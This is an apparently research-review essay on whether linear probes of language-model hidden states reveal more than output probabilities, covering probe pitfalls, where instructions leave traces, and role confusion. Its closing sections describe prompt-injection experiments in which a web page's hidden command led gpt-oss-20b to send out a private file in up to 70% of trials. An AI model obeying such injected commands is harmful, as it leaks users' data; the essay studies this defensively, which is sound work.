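Other tokens' logits can contain information that the YES-NO margin lacks, although the diagnosis of concealment assumes that only hidden states can supply it. The margin depends on the last hidden state along a single direction, w(YES) − w(NO), while the other logits depend on it along many more. Suppose the last state has two numbers and the rows of the unembedding matrix are w(YES) = (1, 0), w(NO) = (−1, 0) and w(True) = (0, 1). A valid conclusion gives the state (2, 1) and an invalid one gives (2, −1). The margin is 4 for both, so its AUC is 0.5, while a probe on the state separates them perfectly. By the table above, this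 is concealment. Yet the logprob of "True" minus the logprob of "YES" is −1 for the valid conclusion and −3 for the invalid one, so anyone who can also see the logprob of "True" can tell them apart without access to the hidden state.

In the image experiments by Fedzechkina and colleagues, the logits for "yes" and "no" contained almost no information about an object's colour, but a few dozen logits revealed it almost as well as the hidden states did.

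A fair test therefore compares the probe with a second classifier trained on the logprobs of many tokens. Both should use the same labelled examples, train-test split and token position. With exact logprobs for D + 1 suitable tokens, a linear classifier can in principle match any linear probe on the last hidden state. If the probe still does better by a clear margin, the extra information probably lies in an earlier layer or at another position, or the last state holds it in a form that a linear classifier can't use. With few training examples, the probe may also do better because its inputs are easier to learn from.

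*Beyond Next Token Probabilities* (2025) describes such an output classifier for detecting false statements and contaminated test data. Its input is the whole distribution at every position, along with the probability of the token that actually came next. Applying this kind of classifier to the replies Orgad trained probes on would test the claim of hidden knowledge much more directly than comparing the probes with the lowest logit.

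The logic experiment does not meet this standard either. The margin used two tokens and required no training, whereas the probe was trained on over a thousand labelled conclusions. For the 0.6B model, the probe also read a middle layer at the answer token, one position after the state that produces the margin. The probe's advantage of 0.076 could come from any of these differences.

### How probes mislead

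A probe can also gain an unfair advantage over output probabilities by learning the task itself. A linear classifier on vectors of D numbers can fit any labelling of up to D + 1 examples, unless the examples happen to line up in a special way. A probe trained on 1,600 prompts, with 4,096 numbers per hidden state, could therefore fit even random labels. *Unraveling Token Prediction Refinement and Identifying Essential Layers in Language Models* (2025) warns for this reason that high probe accuracy is often too easy to reach with high-dimensional states.

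Testing a probe on new examples greatly reduces the risk that it succeeds by memorising, but it can still memorise labels for words that occur in both sets. John Hewitt and Percy Liang proposed a check for this in 2019, called a *control task*. The researcher gives every word a random label, which stays the same wherever the word appears. The model cannot have learned these labels, so a probe that predicts them in new sentences must have memorised them during its own training. If a probe scores 97% on the real task and 92% on the control task, only the five-point difference, called selectivity, is evidence that the representation encodes what the real task tests for.

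A probe's inputs can also inflate its capacity. In *Effectiveness of Hidden-State Probes for Localizing Reasoning Failures* (2026), a classifier that distinguishes two kinds of failed reasoning beat the best baseline without hidden states by 0.055 AUC in an 8B model and 0.049 in a 4B model. The classifier was given an expanded encoding of the model's activations, 40 to 64 times as wide as the hidden states, and it did worse when given the hidden states themselves. The study did not include a random encoding of the same width for comparison, so the extra width may explain part of the advantage.

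Surface cues are a more common problem. In the logic experiment, a probe still had an AUC of 0.817 when the prompt gave the conclusions without their premises, compared with 0.962 with the right premises. Many invalid conclusions were recognisable by themselves, especially negated ones. Where the edit only swapped the roles of people or things and kept the same words, the AUC was 0.592 without premises and 0.915 with them. Those cases are much better evidence that the model had checked the conclusion against the premises.

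Probes lost their advantage when Villuri and colleagues had models write their own conclusions and compared the probes with a classifier based on ten features of the visible answer, such as its length, format and completeness. For the 4B model, with careful labels and new logical structures, this classifier reached an AUC of 0.947 under a strict standard of correctness and 0.970 under a lenient one. Hidden-state probes reached 0.818 and 0.837. Adding the hidden states to the ten features brought no improvement. The models often failed by writing fragments, which surface features can detect. These features would probably be less useful for one-word answers to trivia questions, and this result doesn't refute the studies that used such questions. But without a surface-feature baseline, a probe's success in predicting correctness is hard to interpret.

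Properties of the prompt can also predict the answer. *Code Correctness Is Linearly Decodable from LLM Hidden States Before Generation* (2026) reports that a probe predicted whether a model would write a working program with an AUC of 0.881, while prompt length alone gave 0.657. To check that the probe detected more than length, the study fitted a line relating prompt length to each of the 2,560 numbers in the hidden state and subtracted the fitted values. This removes only linear effects of length, and longer prompts may differ in other ways, such as difficulty.

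In *Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models*, Kirin (2026) used a probe to predict whether Ouro-RLTT, a model that runs its layers four times for each token, would answer logic questions correctly. The probe read the model's hidden states over the first 48 tokens of its reasoning, before it had stated an answer, and reached an AUC of 0.758. The probabilities of the tokens the model had chosen reached only 0.515. On a second set of questions, however, those probabilities combined with a few simple facts about the question did about as well as the hidden states. Question difficulty can't fully explain the probe's performance, because the probe also scored the correct answer higher in 74% of 73 pairs of answers to the same question. But a language model fine-tuned to read the same 48 tokens did about as well as the probe, which means the text itself contained much of the information.

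Poor labels can give a probe something to predict other than correctness. Villuri and colleagues found that if a program marks an answer correct whenever it contains certain keywords, a probe can predict the mark by detecting the keywords. With those labels, probes and the ten surface features scored similarly (0.856 and 0.870). Stricter labelling lowered the share of correct answers from 15.7% to 5.5% and changed which method worked best. In Kirin's maths test, a limit on reply length distorted the labels. With a limit of 224 tokens, 60.6% of answers counted as correct. With 448 tokens, 94.2% of the answers that the program could read were correct. A probe trained on the labels from the 224-token run would partly have learned to predict whether the model would reach the token limit.

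Even a probe that passes all these checks shows only that information can be decoded. Kirin tried to use the probes' information by pushing the hidden states along directions the probes had found, and by running extra loops on questions that looked hard. None of these attempts made the model generate better answers. These results provide no evidence that the model uses the information, but they don't prove that it doesn't, since a different intervention might have worked.

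### Where probes keep an advantage

In three studies from 2026, probes still outperformed output measurements under at least some of these controls. None of the studies compared the probe with a classifier trained on many logprobs, so they show only that probes on hidden states do better than a simple output score or a written answer.

Wang, Qiu and colleagues (2026), in *Implicit Representations of Grammaticality in Language Models*, trained a probe to tell ordinary sentences from copies with words inserted, deleted or shuffled. They then tested it on grammatical errors of the kind linguists study, such as "The cats licked itself". The output score was the average logprob per token of the sentence. These are the 95% intervals for two of the six models:

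| Test | Llama 3.1 8B, logprob | Llama 3.1 8B, probe | OLMo 3 7B, logprob | OLMo 3 7B, probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BLiMP, all sentences together (AUC) | 0.60–0.61 | 0.76 | 0.61–0.62 | 0.71–0.72 |
| BLiMP, matched pairs (accuracy) | 0.78 | 0.84–0.85 | 0.79–0.80 | 0.80–0.81 |
| CoLA (AUC) | 0.68–0.70 | 0.81–0.82 | 0.68–0.70 | 0.74–0.76 |
| SyntaxGym (AUC) | 0.51–0.55 | 0.61–0.66 | 0.52–0.56 | 0.55–0.60 |

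Comparing the first two rows helps explain the gap. A sentence about an unusual topic gets a low logprob even if its grammar is perfect, so differences in topic hide the effect of grammar when the test pools all sentences. In a matched pair, such as "The cats licked themselves" and "The cats licked itself", both sentences have the same topic, so its effect largely cancels. On these pairs, the probe's advantage nearly disappears in OLMo 3 and shrinks to about 0.06 in Llama. The average logprob therefore contains a good deal of information about grammar, but other influences obscure it.

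The probe did worse than the logprob on pairs that were equally grammatical but differed in plausibility, such as an actor winning an award or a battle, so it was not simply detecting strange sentences. It also worked in other languages after training only on English. On Russian sentences with Llama 3.1 8B, the AUC was 0.58 for the probe and 0.46 for the logprob. Adding the logprob to the probe's inputs brought no consistent improvement, which suggests that the hidden states already contained any information about grammar that the logprob could add.

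*Structured but Silent* (Choo, Song and colleagues, 2026) reports a much larger gap in a study of what a user's request requires. Each request had three labels: whether it needs outside information, whether it needs calculation or other processing, and whether it changes something in the world, as a booking does. In four models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, linear probes predicted the labels from the hidden state at the last token of the prompt. For each label, the probe used the layer that had worked best on separate validation requests. The probes got all three labels right for 92.5 to 94.8% of 920 new requests. When given an explanation of the labels and four examples and asked to classify requests in words, the same models got all three right for only 54.3 to 69.5%.

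Much of this difference comes from the probes' training on 1,600 labelled requests. The labels followed conventions that four examples can't fully convey. For instance, a request to find a hotel counted as changing nothing even if the user obviously meant to book one. A classifier that counted words and fragments of words, trained on the same requests without any language model, reached 86.0%, far better than any of the models' written classifications. Probes on the hidden states scored 6.5 to 8.8 percentage points higher than that classifier.

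The probes' advantage over text-only classifiers was larger on requests with misleading words. One request asked how many cables were listed in a report titled "Current Stock", which sounds like a request for live data, but the prompt gave the number. On 220 such requests, the probes got all three labels right for 58.2 to 62.3%, compared with 38.6% for the best text-only classifier. The probes recovered something about the meaning of the requests that the text-only classifiers missed. Choo and colleagues did not test whether the models use this information when they choose a tool.

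Campos, Klassert and Ulges (2026), in *Which Signals of Code Correctness Survive Distribution Shift?*, came closer to testing use. They asked Qwen3-Coder-30B and gpt-oss-20b whether programs were correct, took the single-word verdict, and tried to predict whether the verdict was right. The output score was the probability of the word the model had chosen. To find the part of the hidden state that controls the verdict, they took the states for two programs, h(b) and h(s), and replaced part of the first with the corresponding part of the second:

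h′ = h(b) + RRᵀ(h(s) − h(b))

The columns of R are perpendicular directions of length 1, and RRᵀ keeps only the part of the difference that lies along them. The researchers adjusted R until the model, continuing from h′, gave the verdict it had given for the second program. They then trained a probe to predict a yes or no from those directions alone and measured confidence by how far its output was from 50%. This measure avoids the weakness of linear probes in detecting indecision, because a clear yes and a clear no both count as confident.

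For Qwen3-Coder, this probe's AUC was 0.11 higher than the output probability's. It was still 0.09 higher when the researchers trained on one programming language and tested on another, and 0.04 higher than that of the best method that did not use interventions. For gpt-oss they found no consistent advantage, and no method transferred reliably between two collections of programming problems. Campos and colleagues caution that replacing part of a state may change the verdict through a pathway the model does not normally use.

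## Where does an instruction leave its trace inside a model?

A probe takes its input from particular layers and token positions, so its success depends on which ones the researcher chooses. With the prompt "Reply in French. Is Lyon in France?", a researcher could look for the instruction at its three words, at the words of the question, at the last token before the reply, or in the reply. Experiments on models with up to about ten billion parameters have examined all four places and found very different signals.

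### The judged text and the answer

In *Instructions shape Production of Language, not Processing*, Waldis, Choshen and colleagues (2026) gave models a short text and asked them to answer "yes" or "no". The five tasks were to judge whether the text was grammatical, contained a stereotype, reasoned coherently, fitted everyday knowledge, or ended with a conclusion that followed from the preceding story. The main models came from the Llama 3.1, OLMo 2 and Qwen 2.5 families. The researchers tested each model with three prompt arrangements: the instruction before the text, the instruction after it, and four solved examples with no instruction.

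At every layer, the researchers averaged the hidden states over the tokens of the judged text and trained a linear probe to predict the correct verdict. They did the same for the output tokens. The probes measure how accurately the verdict, such as whether a sentence is grammatical, can be decoded from the hidden states, not whether the instruction itself can be decoded. The instruction counts as having an effect if this accuracy changes with the arrangement.

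| | Judged text | Output tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Largest spread in probe accuracy across arrangements | ±0.7 points | ±2.2 points |
| Correlation of probe accuracy with the accuracy of the model's answers | −0.15 | 0.62 |
| Change in probe accuracy under an unrelated instruction | −2.0 points | −10.0 points |

The correlation is Kendall's τ, which here compares two rankings of the combinations of model, task and arrangement, one by probe accuracy and the other by answer accuracy. If there are no ties, a τ of 0.62 means that the rankings put 81% of pairs in the same order. A τ of −0.15 means that they agree on about 43% of pairs, slightly fewer than the 50% expected by chance. The unrelated instruction in the last row asked whether the text contained the letter "a" a certain number of times.

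Attention only carries information forward, so an instruction that follows the text cannot affect the text's hidden states. Putting the instruction last therefore gives a baseline without any instruction. The small spread at the judged text means that putting "Is this grammatical?" first barely helps a linear probe find grammaticality there. The models apparently compute such properties with or without an instruction.

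Within each task, the probe's verdicts on the judged text correlated with the model's answers to individual examples (τ between 0.15 and 0.37), so this position has some relevance to behaviour. For the output tokens, the correlations ranged from 0.22 to 0.70, but some of that may be automatic, because the hidden state at an emitted "yes" contains the word "yes" from the first layer on. A probe there may partly be detecting the answer the model has already given. Consistent with this explanation, the probes on output tokens agreed with the model's answers most often in the early layers.

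### Blocking attention to the instruction

A correlation can't show how the instruction reaches the answer, so Waldis and colleagues also blocked attention between groups of tokens. This prevents information from flowing directly between the groups without changing the prompt. When the instruction comes before the judged text, it can reach the answer in two ways. The output position can attend to the instruction directly, or the text can attend to the instruction and the output position can then attend to the text.

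| Block | Can the text attend to the instruction? | Can the output? | Change in accuracy of answers | Change in probe accuracy on the text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt-only | No | Yes | −4.0 points | −0.8 points |
| Full | No | No | −58.0 points | −0.8 points |

The models answered almost as well as before when the prompt-only block removed the indirect path, but their answers became far worse when the full block removed both paths. The direct path is therefore enough to produce most of the instruction's effect on the answer, which the correlations alone could not have established.

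The 58 points overstate how much the models' judgement suffered. The instruction also told them to answer only with "yes" or "no", and the scoring accepted nothing else. Accuracy was about 66% with the instruction first, so the full block reduced it to about 8%. Random guessing between "yes" and "no" would have scored about 50% if the two verdicts were equally common, so most of the lost points must come from replies in the wrong form. Waldis and colleagues acknowledge this problem and treat 58 points as an upper bound. The probe on the output tokens lost only 3.0 points under the full block, which also suggests that the verdict was still largely decodable but the models no longer used it properly in their replies.

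The averages combine tasks with different results. Under the prompt-only block, accuracy fell by 13 points on grammar but rose by 6 on the stories. The text's ability to attend to the instruction therefore does matter for grammar, at least in these models.

The instruction controlled whether the models gave a usable answer, but it changed the probing results on the judged text by less than a point. A researcher who probed only that text might have concluded that the models had not registered the instruction. But the study's title goes further than its evidence, because Waldis and colleagues did not train a probe to identify the instruction from the judged text. Such a probe might succeed, since attention can carry information from the instruction into the model's representation of the text. The probes they did train passed control tasks, so memorisation is an unlikely explanation for the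 results, but control tasks can't reveal information that a probe wasn't trained to find.

### From the instruction to the last token

Two studies used *activation patching* to trace an instruction's effect from the words of the instruction to the answer. This method copies whole hidden states from the model's run on one prompt into its run on another, at chosen layers and positions, and checks whether the answer changes.

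Pola and Balasubramanian (2025), in *Where does an LLM begin computing an instruction?*, used prompts that differed in a single keyword. One prompt listed "glyph: sigma" and "fruit: orange" and asked for the value of "glyph". The other had the same list but asked for "fruit". In three Llama models with 1 to 8 billion parameters, copying the keyword's hidden state at an early layer from the second prompt into the first often changed the answer from "sigma" to "orange". Copying it after a certain layer, which the researchers call the onset, had almost no effect.

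The pattern was reversed at the last token of the prompt. Copying its hidden state had almost no effect before the onset and began to change answers after it, though never as often as the early copies at the keyword. By the onset, later positions have probably already received the relevant information from the keyword, so changing the keyword's hidden state after that has little effect.

Probes can therefore mislead. In a late layer, a probe at the keyword could probably still tell "glyph" from "fruit", because the residual stream tends to keep what earlier layers put there, even though the model no longer uses that copy. In an early layer, a probe at the last token might find nothing, although the instruction later determines the answer. The onset also varied between tasks and models, so a researcher can't safely choose a single layer in advance.

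Bigoulaeva, Rohweder and colleagues (2026), in *Patches of Nonlinearity*, studied the hidden states at the last token of an instruction, usually a full stop. They call these states *instruction vectors*. They gave OLMo 2 models instructions such as "Given an adjective, state its antonym", followed by the adjective. The adjective comes after the full stop, so the hidden states there cannot depend on it. Anything they contain about the task must be a summary the model made in advance. A linear probe on these states identified with over 98% accuracy which of eight tasks an instruction described, even though each task came in 200 wordings. But the wordings of one task probably share words such as "antonym", so the probe may have detected only vocabulary.

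The patching results are stronger evidence. The researchers replaced the instruction with a meaningless filler token, gave the filler the hidden state from the full stop, and measured how high the right answer ranked among the next tokens. The answer's rank improved, so the instruction vector can produce part of the instruction's effect without its words. Copying the states of two layers together often improved the rank by more than the sum of the improvements from copying each alone. Someone who patches only one layer at a time could therefore find little effect at each and wrongly conclude that the position doesn't matter.

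The best position to probe also depends on the instruction's wording. One task read "Given an animal, state whether or not it can fly. Print 'yes' or 'no'." The researchers traced the strongest routes from prompt tokens to the answer in the smallest models, and most of these routes started at the first full stop, where the instruction was already essentially complete. A probe at the end of the instruction might have missed the trace.

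Bigoulaeva and colleagues also report that models can form these summaries before any instruction tuning, but need the tuning to use them to select the right later computations. If that is correct, an instruction can be decodable in an untuned model that hardly uses it. Waldis and colleagues found a similar pattern for verdicts. Tuning barely changed probe accuracy on the judged text but raised it considerably at the output tokens.

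### Can hidden states predict whether a model will comply?

Researchers can also probe for whether a model will follow an instruction, which is separate from the instruction's content. In *Do LLMs “know” internally when they follow instructions?*, Heo, Heinze-Deml and colleagues (2024) paired 100 writing tasks, such as a résumé or a joke, with five types of instruction, such as including certain keywords or ending with a given sentence. A program checked whether each reply complied. They then trained linear probes to predict compliance from the hidden state at the end of the prompt, before the model had written anything. They tested four models from the Llama 2, Mistral and Phi-3 families, which are now old.

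| Model | AUC on new tasks | AUC on new types of instruction |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 0.77 | 0.52 |
| Llama 2 13B | 0.83 | 0.56 |
| Mistral 7B | 0.74 | 0.50 |
| Phi-3 mini | 0.88 | 0.55 |

Heo and colleagues conclude that the models have a direction for following instructions, which works across tasks but not across types of instruction. Increasing the number of types to 25 did not help. The gap between the columns may have a simpler explanation. The new tasks came with the same five types of instruction as the training tasks, so a probe could do well by recognising the type and learning how often the model obeys it. Phi-3, for instance, followed every instruction about how often to use a keyword. This shortcut doesn't work for unfamiliar types, where the AUC falls almost to 0.5. Computing the AUC separately within each familiar type would show how much the shortcut contributes.

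An intervention gives some support to the original interpretation. When the researchers pushed the last layer's state along the probe's direction, the share of replies that complied rose by 2 to 6 percentage points, while random directions lowered it. They trained the probe on the same prompts used in this test, but report only slightly worse results on held-out prompts. However, the direction aligned more closely with changes in a prompt's wording than with the difficulty of the instruction or the familiarity of the task, so it may partly reflect whether the model handles the wording well.

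*How LLMs Follow Instructions* (Rocchetti and Ferrara, 2026) seems to contradict these results. Rocchetti and Ferrara trained probes to detect whether a reply satisfied its prompt in nine tasks, including word limits, topics and valid JSON. Accuracy stayed near chance (50%) between the end of the prompt and the start of the reply. It rose sharply once the reply began, remained between 85 and 95%, and peaked at the token that ends the reply. They conclude that models monitor their compliance as they write and do not plan it in advance.

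However, the researchers had collected these replies beforehand, rather than having the models write them in response to the prompts, and created failures by swapping them. A correct 20-word sentence, for example, served as a wrong reply to a request for five words. The hidden states before the reply depend only on the prompt, and the same prompt came with both right and wrong replies, so no probe could have predicted which would follow. This design guaranteed accuracy near chance, so the result is not evidence about planning. In the experiments by Heo and colleagues, the labels came from the model's own replies, so a probe could in principle predict them.

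The high accuracy during the reply shows that hidden states reflect whether a text fits its prompt, but not that a model checks its own writing, since the hidden states would presumably reflect a mismatch in anyone's text. Results from both studies give little sign of a general "instruction followed" signal, because a single probe for all nine tasks did worse than the best specialised probes, and most probes transferred poorly to other tasks.

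### How long the trace lasts

As a reply gets longer, the prompt makes up a smaller share of what the model can attend to. Xiang (2026), in *A Conditional No-Hair Theorem for Transformers*, measured how quickly its influence fades. Two prompts, which might differ in one word or in language, came before the same passage of human-written text. Because the passage was identical, any difference between the hidden states at its tokens must have come from the prompts. Beyond the first layers of trained models, the difference after t tokens shrank roughly as

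difference ∝ t^(−α), with α between about 0.55 and 0.7

Between the 10th and the 1,000th token, the prompt's effect on the hidden states at later positions falls to between 4 and 8% of its earlier size. The variation caused by the passages stays about the same, so the prompt also becomes harder to decode. The hidden states at the prompt's own tokens do not fade, though.

In an ordinary reply, the text already written can keep a model following an instruction. After ten French words, the next word will probably be French even if the instruction now has almost no direct influence. The text can't do this for an instruction to end the reply with "merci", because nothing in it reflects that instruction until the last word. A probe that detects "reply in French" late in the reply may therefore be detecting the French text. Holding the text fixed, as Xiang did, removes this confusion, but it also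 removes the usual way a model keeps following an instruction. The prompts in these measurements were also mostly not instructions, and a model might retain an instruction better than an incidental detail.

Xiang also intervened by increasing later tokens' attention to the prompt. Models then followed instructions more often, but they predicted text slightly less well and began to repeat the instructions in their replies. Fading attention is therefore one reason models fail to follow instructions, although increasing attention doesn't fix the problem without side effects.

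### Thinking about one thing while writing another

Some instructions change a model's hidden states without requiring any change in the text. In one experiment, researchers told models to write a given sentence and either to think or not to think about an unrelated word while writing it. They supplied the sentence as the reply, so the text was identical in both cases. They measured how closely the hidden states aligned with a direction that represents the word. The alignment was stronger under "think about" than under "don't think about" in all 14 open-weight models they tried, which had between 0.3 and 235 billion parameters. Both prompts contained the word, so its presence in the prompt can't explain the difference. The result replicated an earlier finding on Claude models.

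The replication measured output probabilities only for the words of the required sentence. The Qwen and Gemma models gave a high probability to copying it correctly under either instruction, except at the final token, where models told to think about the word often preferred to continue with a comma or something similar. Before that point, the probabilities of the required words contained little trace of the instruction. The replication did not compare the full output distributions, which might have revealed a trace earlier, for example through a small rise in the probability of the word the models were told to think about.

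### Taken in but not carried out

If a model is told to reply in French and answers in English, it may have failed to take in the instruction, or it may have taken it in and failed to act on it. When a model writes out its reasoning, the text sometimes shows which. *Where Instruction Hierarchy Breaks* (2026) defines an *identification failure* as a disobedient reply whose reasoning omits or misstates a relevant instruction. In a *response realization failure*, the reasoning reaches the right decision and the reply departs from it. (A further category covers wrong decisions between conflicting instructions.)

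Camassa and Shiller (2026), in *Do as I Say, Not as I Do*, found cases where a model reasoned correctly and then gave the wrong reply. They told 13 models to answer every question with a fixed reply, such as "USA", and then inserted up to 50 earlier turns in which the assistant appeared to have answered differently, such as with "EU". Hermes-4 70B followed such instructions in 68% of trials with reasoning switched on and in 2% without it. In some of the remaining trials with reasoning, it reached the instructed answer in its reasoning but then gave the other one. *When Built-in Thinking Helps and Hurts* (2026) gives two similar examples involving length limits and other writing constraints, but doesn't estimate how common they are.

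A mention of an instruction in a model's reasoning is good evidence that the model took it in, but an omission is weaker evidence that it didn't, since a model can act on things it doesn't write down. Asking the model is no more reliable. When Camassa and Shiller had models predict whether they would follow the instruction, Llama 3.3 70B predicted that it would in only 13.8% of trials but followed it in 93.1%.

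Output probabilities can separate the two kinds of failure when the instruction concerns a specific word. Rana (2026), in *Semantic Gravity Wells*, asked Qwen2.5-7B questions with one-word answers, such as the capital of France, and told it not to use the obvious word. The model's most likely answer still contained the forbidden word in many cases. Rana compared the word's probability with and without the prohibition:

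| Probability of the word without the prohibition | Change when the model obeyed | Change when it disobeyed |
|---|---|---|
| 0.8 or more | −0.90 | −0.19 |
| Below 0.2 | −0.02 | +0.41 |

When the word was already likely, the prohibition lowered its probability even in the failures, but not by enough. On average, then, the model had processed some of the instruction but applied it too weakly. The contrast between the columns is partly automatic, because a failure by definition leaves the word with a high probability, but this can't explain why the probability fell at all.

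In the 62 failures where the word was unlikely to begin with, the prohibition made it much more likely. The instruction clearly affected the output, but perhaps only by mentioning the word. A prompt that mentions the word without forbidding it would show how much the mention contributes. If that prompt raised the probability just as much, the outputs would give no evidence that the model had processed "do not".

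The hidden states show where runs in which the model obeyed diverge from those in which it didn't. According to the logit lens, the forbidden word emerged only in the last six of the 28 layers. With the prohibition, its probability peaked and then fell when the model obeyed, but kept rising when it didn't. Replacing the late-layer states with those from a run without the prohibition raised the word's probability by up to 0.38 in the successful cases, while replacing early ones had no effect. The amount of attention to the instruction didn't distinguish the two outcomes. The model attended more to the forbidden word than to "Do not" in 90% of failures and 93% of successes.

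For a reply that disobeys, each measurement can supply a different kind of evidence:

| Measurement | Evidence that the model took the instruction in | Why the opposite result is weaker |
|---|---|---|
| Written reasoning | It states the instruction correctly | The model may use what it doesn't write |
| Output probabilities with and without the instruction | They move in the instructed direction, and a mere mention doesn't move them | The effect may lie in other tokens or come later in the reply |
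| Probe | It separates the instruction from a mere mention of the same words | The information may be in another layer or position |
| Patching into a prompt without the instruction | The model starts to obey | One layer or one position may not be enough |

Patching could also show where a single reply went wrong. A researcher could copy the hidden states from the end of the ignored instruction to answer in French into a prompt that contains only a simple question. If the model then answers in French, the states contained a usable form of the instruction, and the original failure happened later, when the model had to apply it to a harder question or against a competing pattern.

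## Can outputs show which role a model assigned to a text?

Whether a model should follow an instruction depends on the instruction's role as well as its words. "Send this file to Anna" is a command if the user writes it, but only part of the page if it appears on a web page the user asked the model to summarise. Chat formats mark each message's role with special tokens around it, called role tags. Developers train models to give system messages priority over user messages and to treat tool results, such as the text of a web page, only as information. Security researchers use the term *prompt injection* when a model obeys a command hidden in outside text.

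Researchers can test whether a model respects these priorities by moving an instruction from one role to another and comparing the replies. *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion* (Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell, 2026) points out that if the reply doesn't change, the model may have misread the role, or it may have read the role correctly and ignored its priority.

### What the replies leave open

Suppose the system message and the user ask for different languages, and a researcher then swaps the two requests. Three simple ways of deciding would give these replies:

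| How the model decides | System: French, user: English | System: English, user: French |
|---|---|---|
| It obeys the system message | French | English |
| It obeys the latest instruction | English | French |
| It prefers English | English | English |

One test gives a model conflicting instructions to reply in English and in French, then swaps which role each comes from. A model biased toward English replies in English both times, whether or not it can tell the roles apart. A changed reply doesn't prove role recognition either, because the swap also changes which instruction comes last, and a model may simply follow the latest one. The test shows even less without a conflict, because a model should follow "reply in French" from either role, so an unchanged reply is correct.

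In 2025, Yilin Geng and colleagues tested conflicts of this kind, including one in which the system message asked for at least ten sentences and the user asked for fewer than five. *Who is In Charge?* (Zeng, 2025) reports their finding that models often ignored the system message's priority and sometimes followed their own tendencies, such as giving longer replies. *The Illusion of Role Separation* (Wang, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) raises a similar doubt about whether models trained to resist prompt injection have learned to tell roles apart or have only memorised familiar attacks.

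If output probabilities shift when a researcher changes only a text's role tag, the tag has affected the model, but the shift doesn't identify the role the model assigned to the text. Recovering a system message from logprobs doesn't identify that role either.

### Role probes

Ye and colleagues looked for the assigned role in the hidden states. A probe trained on ordinary conversations could learn the style and ignore the tag, because the two nearly always agree. User messages tend to contain questions, for example, and a model's reasoning often contains phrases like "The user wants".

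To avoid this, they took 250 passages of web text for each model and made five versions of each passage, wrapped in system, user, reasoning, assistant or tool tags. The versions differed only in their tags and in filler text that kept the passages at comparable positions. At each layer, they trained a linear probe to predict the role from the hidden state of a single token in the passage, excluding the tag tokens. The probe gives a probability for each role.

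They then applied the probes to a short conversation about growing tomatoes with gpt-oss-20b, an open-weight OpenAI model with about 20 billion parameters. The table gives the average probability of the role that matches each text's style:

| Style of the text | Correct tags | No tags | Everything in user tags |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model's reasoning | 85% | 83% | 85% |
| User | 74% | 75% | 82% |
| Assistant | 96% | 92% | 92% |

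Removing the tags or using the wrong ones barely changed the scores. Inside user tags, text in the style of the model's reasoning had a user probability of only 2%. The pattern also held in 200 conversations with each of four models. When Ye and colleagues put user-written messages inside tool tags, the average user probability stayed between 76 and 88%. They conclude that style and tags affect the same internal feature, that style has the stronger effect when the two conflict, and that the role boundary "does not exist in latent space" (the hidden states).

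### Is the real tag missing from the hidden states?

The last part of that conclusion goes further than the evidence. The same experiment shows that tool tags did leave a trace in user-written text:

| Model | Tool probability in user tags | Tool probability in tool tags | User probability in user tags | User probability in tool tags |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-20b | 0.0% | 9.3% | 99.7% | 87.6% |
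| gpt-oss-120b | 3.8% | 10.1% | 88.2% | 85.2% |
| Nemotron-3-Nano | 5.3% | 18.2% | 88.1% | 78.7% |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 4.1% | 19.5% | 83.6% | 75.7% |

In the Qwen model, the user role was about 20 times as probable as the tool role inside user tags, but only about 4 times as probable inside tool tags. In gpt-oss-20b, the ratio fell from more than 1,900 to about 9. A shift like this could identify the tag reliably even though "user" is more probable than "tool" inside both tags, just as the small Qwen model's YES-NO margin separated valid conclusions from invalid ones while the model answered YES to all of them. The averages don't show how consistent the shift is from token to token, but an AUC for telling the two tags apart on the same text would.

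The hidden state may also encode the tag along a direction other than the probe's. Suppose a hidden state has two numbers, and ordinary web text gives (1, 1) inside reasoning tags and (−1, −1) inside tool tags. A probe trained on this text would probably weight both numbers equally and label any state with a positive sum as reasoning. Suppose also that reasoning-style text adds 5 to the first number only. Inside tool tags, its state is (4, −1), which sums to 3, so the probe labels it as reasoning. But the second number is still −1, as for other text in tool tags, and a probe that used only that number would get the tag right every time. In a footnote, Ye and colleagues allow for something like this by limiting their claim of a shared feature to overlapping linear projections.

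A decisive experiment would train a new probe on text whose style does not predict its tags. Researchers would collect passages in the style of users, assistants, tool results and model reasoning, and put every passage inside every set of tags. They would then test the probe on passages in a style it had not seen in training. If it identified the tags, the hidden states would contain the real role alongside the imitated one, and the model's mistake would be using the wrong one.

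If such probes failed at every layer, the text's own hidden states would probably not encode the tag, at least not linearly. The model could still access the tag, because the tag tokens have their own hidden states and later positions can attend to them directly.

No published study appears to have run this experiment with real role tags. Yu, Xing and colleagues (2026) came closest in *Readable Before Actionable*, but they defined roles by the wording of a user message. "Calculate 24 plus 76" is an instruction after "Execute this request" and data after "Summarize this note". The calculation appeared with or without quotation marks. In the strictest test, the pairing of roles with quotation marks was reversed between the training and test data, so a probe that relied on the marks would fail. The probes identified the role with an AUC of 0.924 on Qwen2.5-7B and 0.918 on Llama-3.1-8B, while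 a classifier using length, punctuation and other surface features scored 0.508.

The probes therefore did not depend on quotation marks, but quotation marks are a much weaker cue than a distinctive writing style. The surface classifier also had no access to the words. Probes did well on new paraphrases (0.951 and 0.943), but different ways of asking for a summary may share vocabulary. A classifier trained on the words would show how well vocabulary alone predicts the role. The study did not test how well output probabilities identify the role.

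Yu and colleagues also tested whether the direction between instructions and data affects behaviour. They took pairs of prompts, one asking for the weather and one for a calculation, and copied only the component along this direction from one prompt's hidden state to the other's. In layers 18 to 22 of the Qwen model, this changed the chosen tool in 82 to 98% of 100 pairs. Copying everything except that component changed it in only 4 to 7%. However, both prompts in each pair contained instructions, so they differed in the tool requested, not in role. The direction can't represent role alone, because copying the component along it usually changed which tool the model chose.

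### Does the measured role affect behaviour?

The role probes may measure something that the model acts on, even if the real tag is still present. Ye and colleagues had gpt-oss-20b summarise web pages that also contained an unauthorised command to send out a private file. The command's wording stayed the same over 1,000 trials, but the surrounding text varied. Before the model acted, the researchers measured the average probability that the probes gave to the user role at the command's tokens, then grouped the trials by this average. The model obeyed the command in 2% of trials in the lowest group and 70% in the highest.

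The score still predicted obedience after a statistical adjustment for the role that the surrounding text suggested. This makes it useful as a warning sign, but it may not measure what causes the model to obey. The surrounding text might raise the user probability and separately make obedience more likely, for instance by making the command stand out from the rest of the page.

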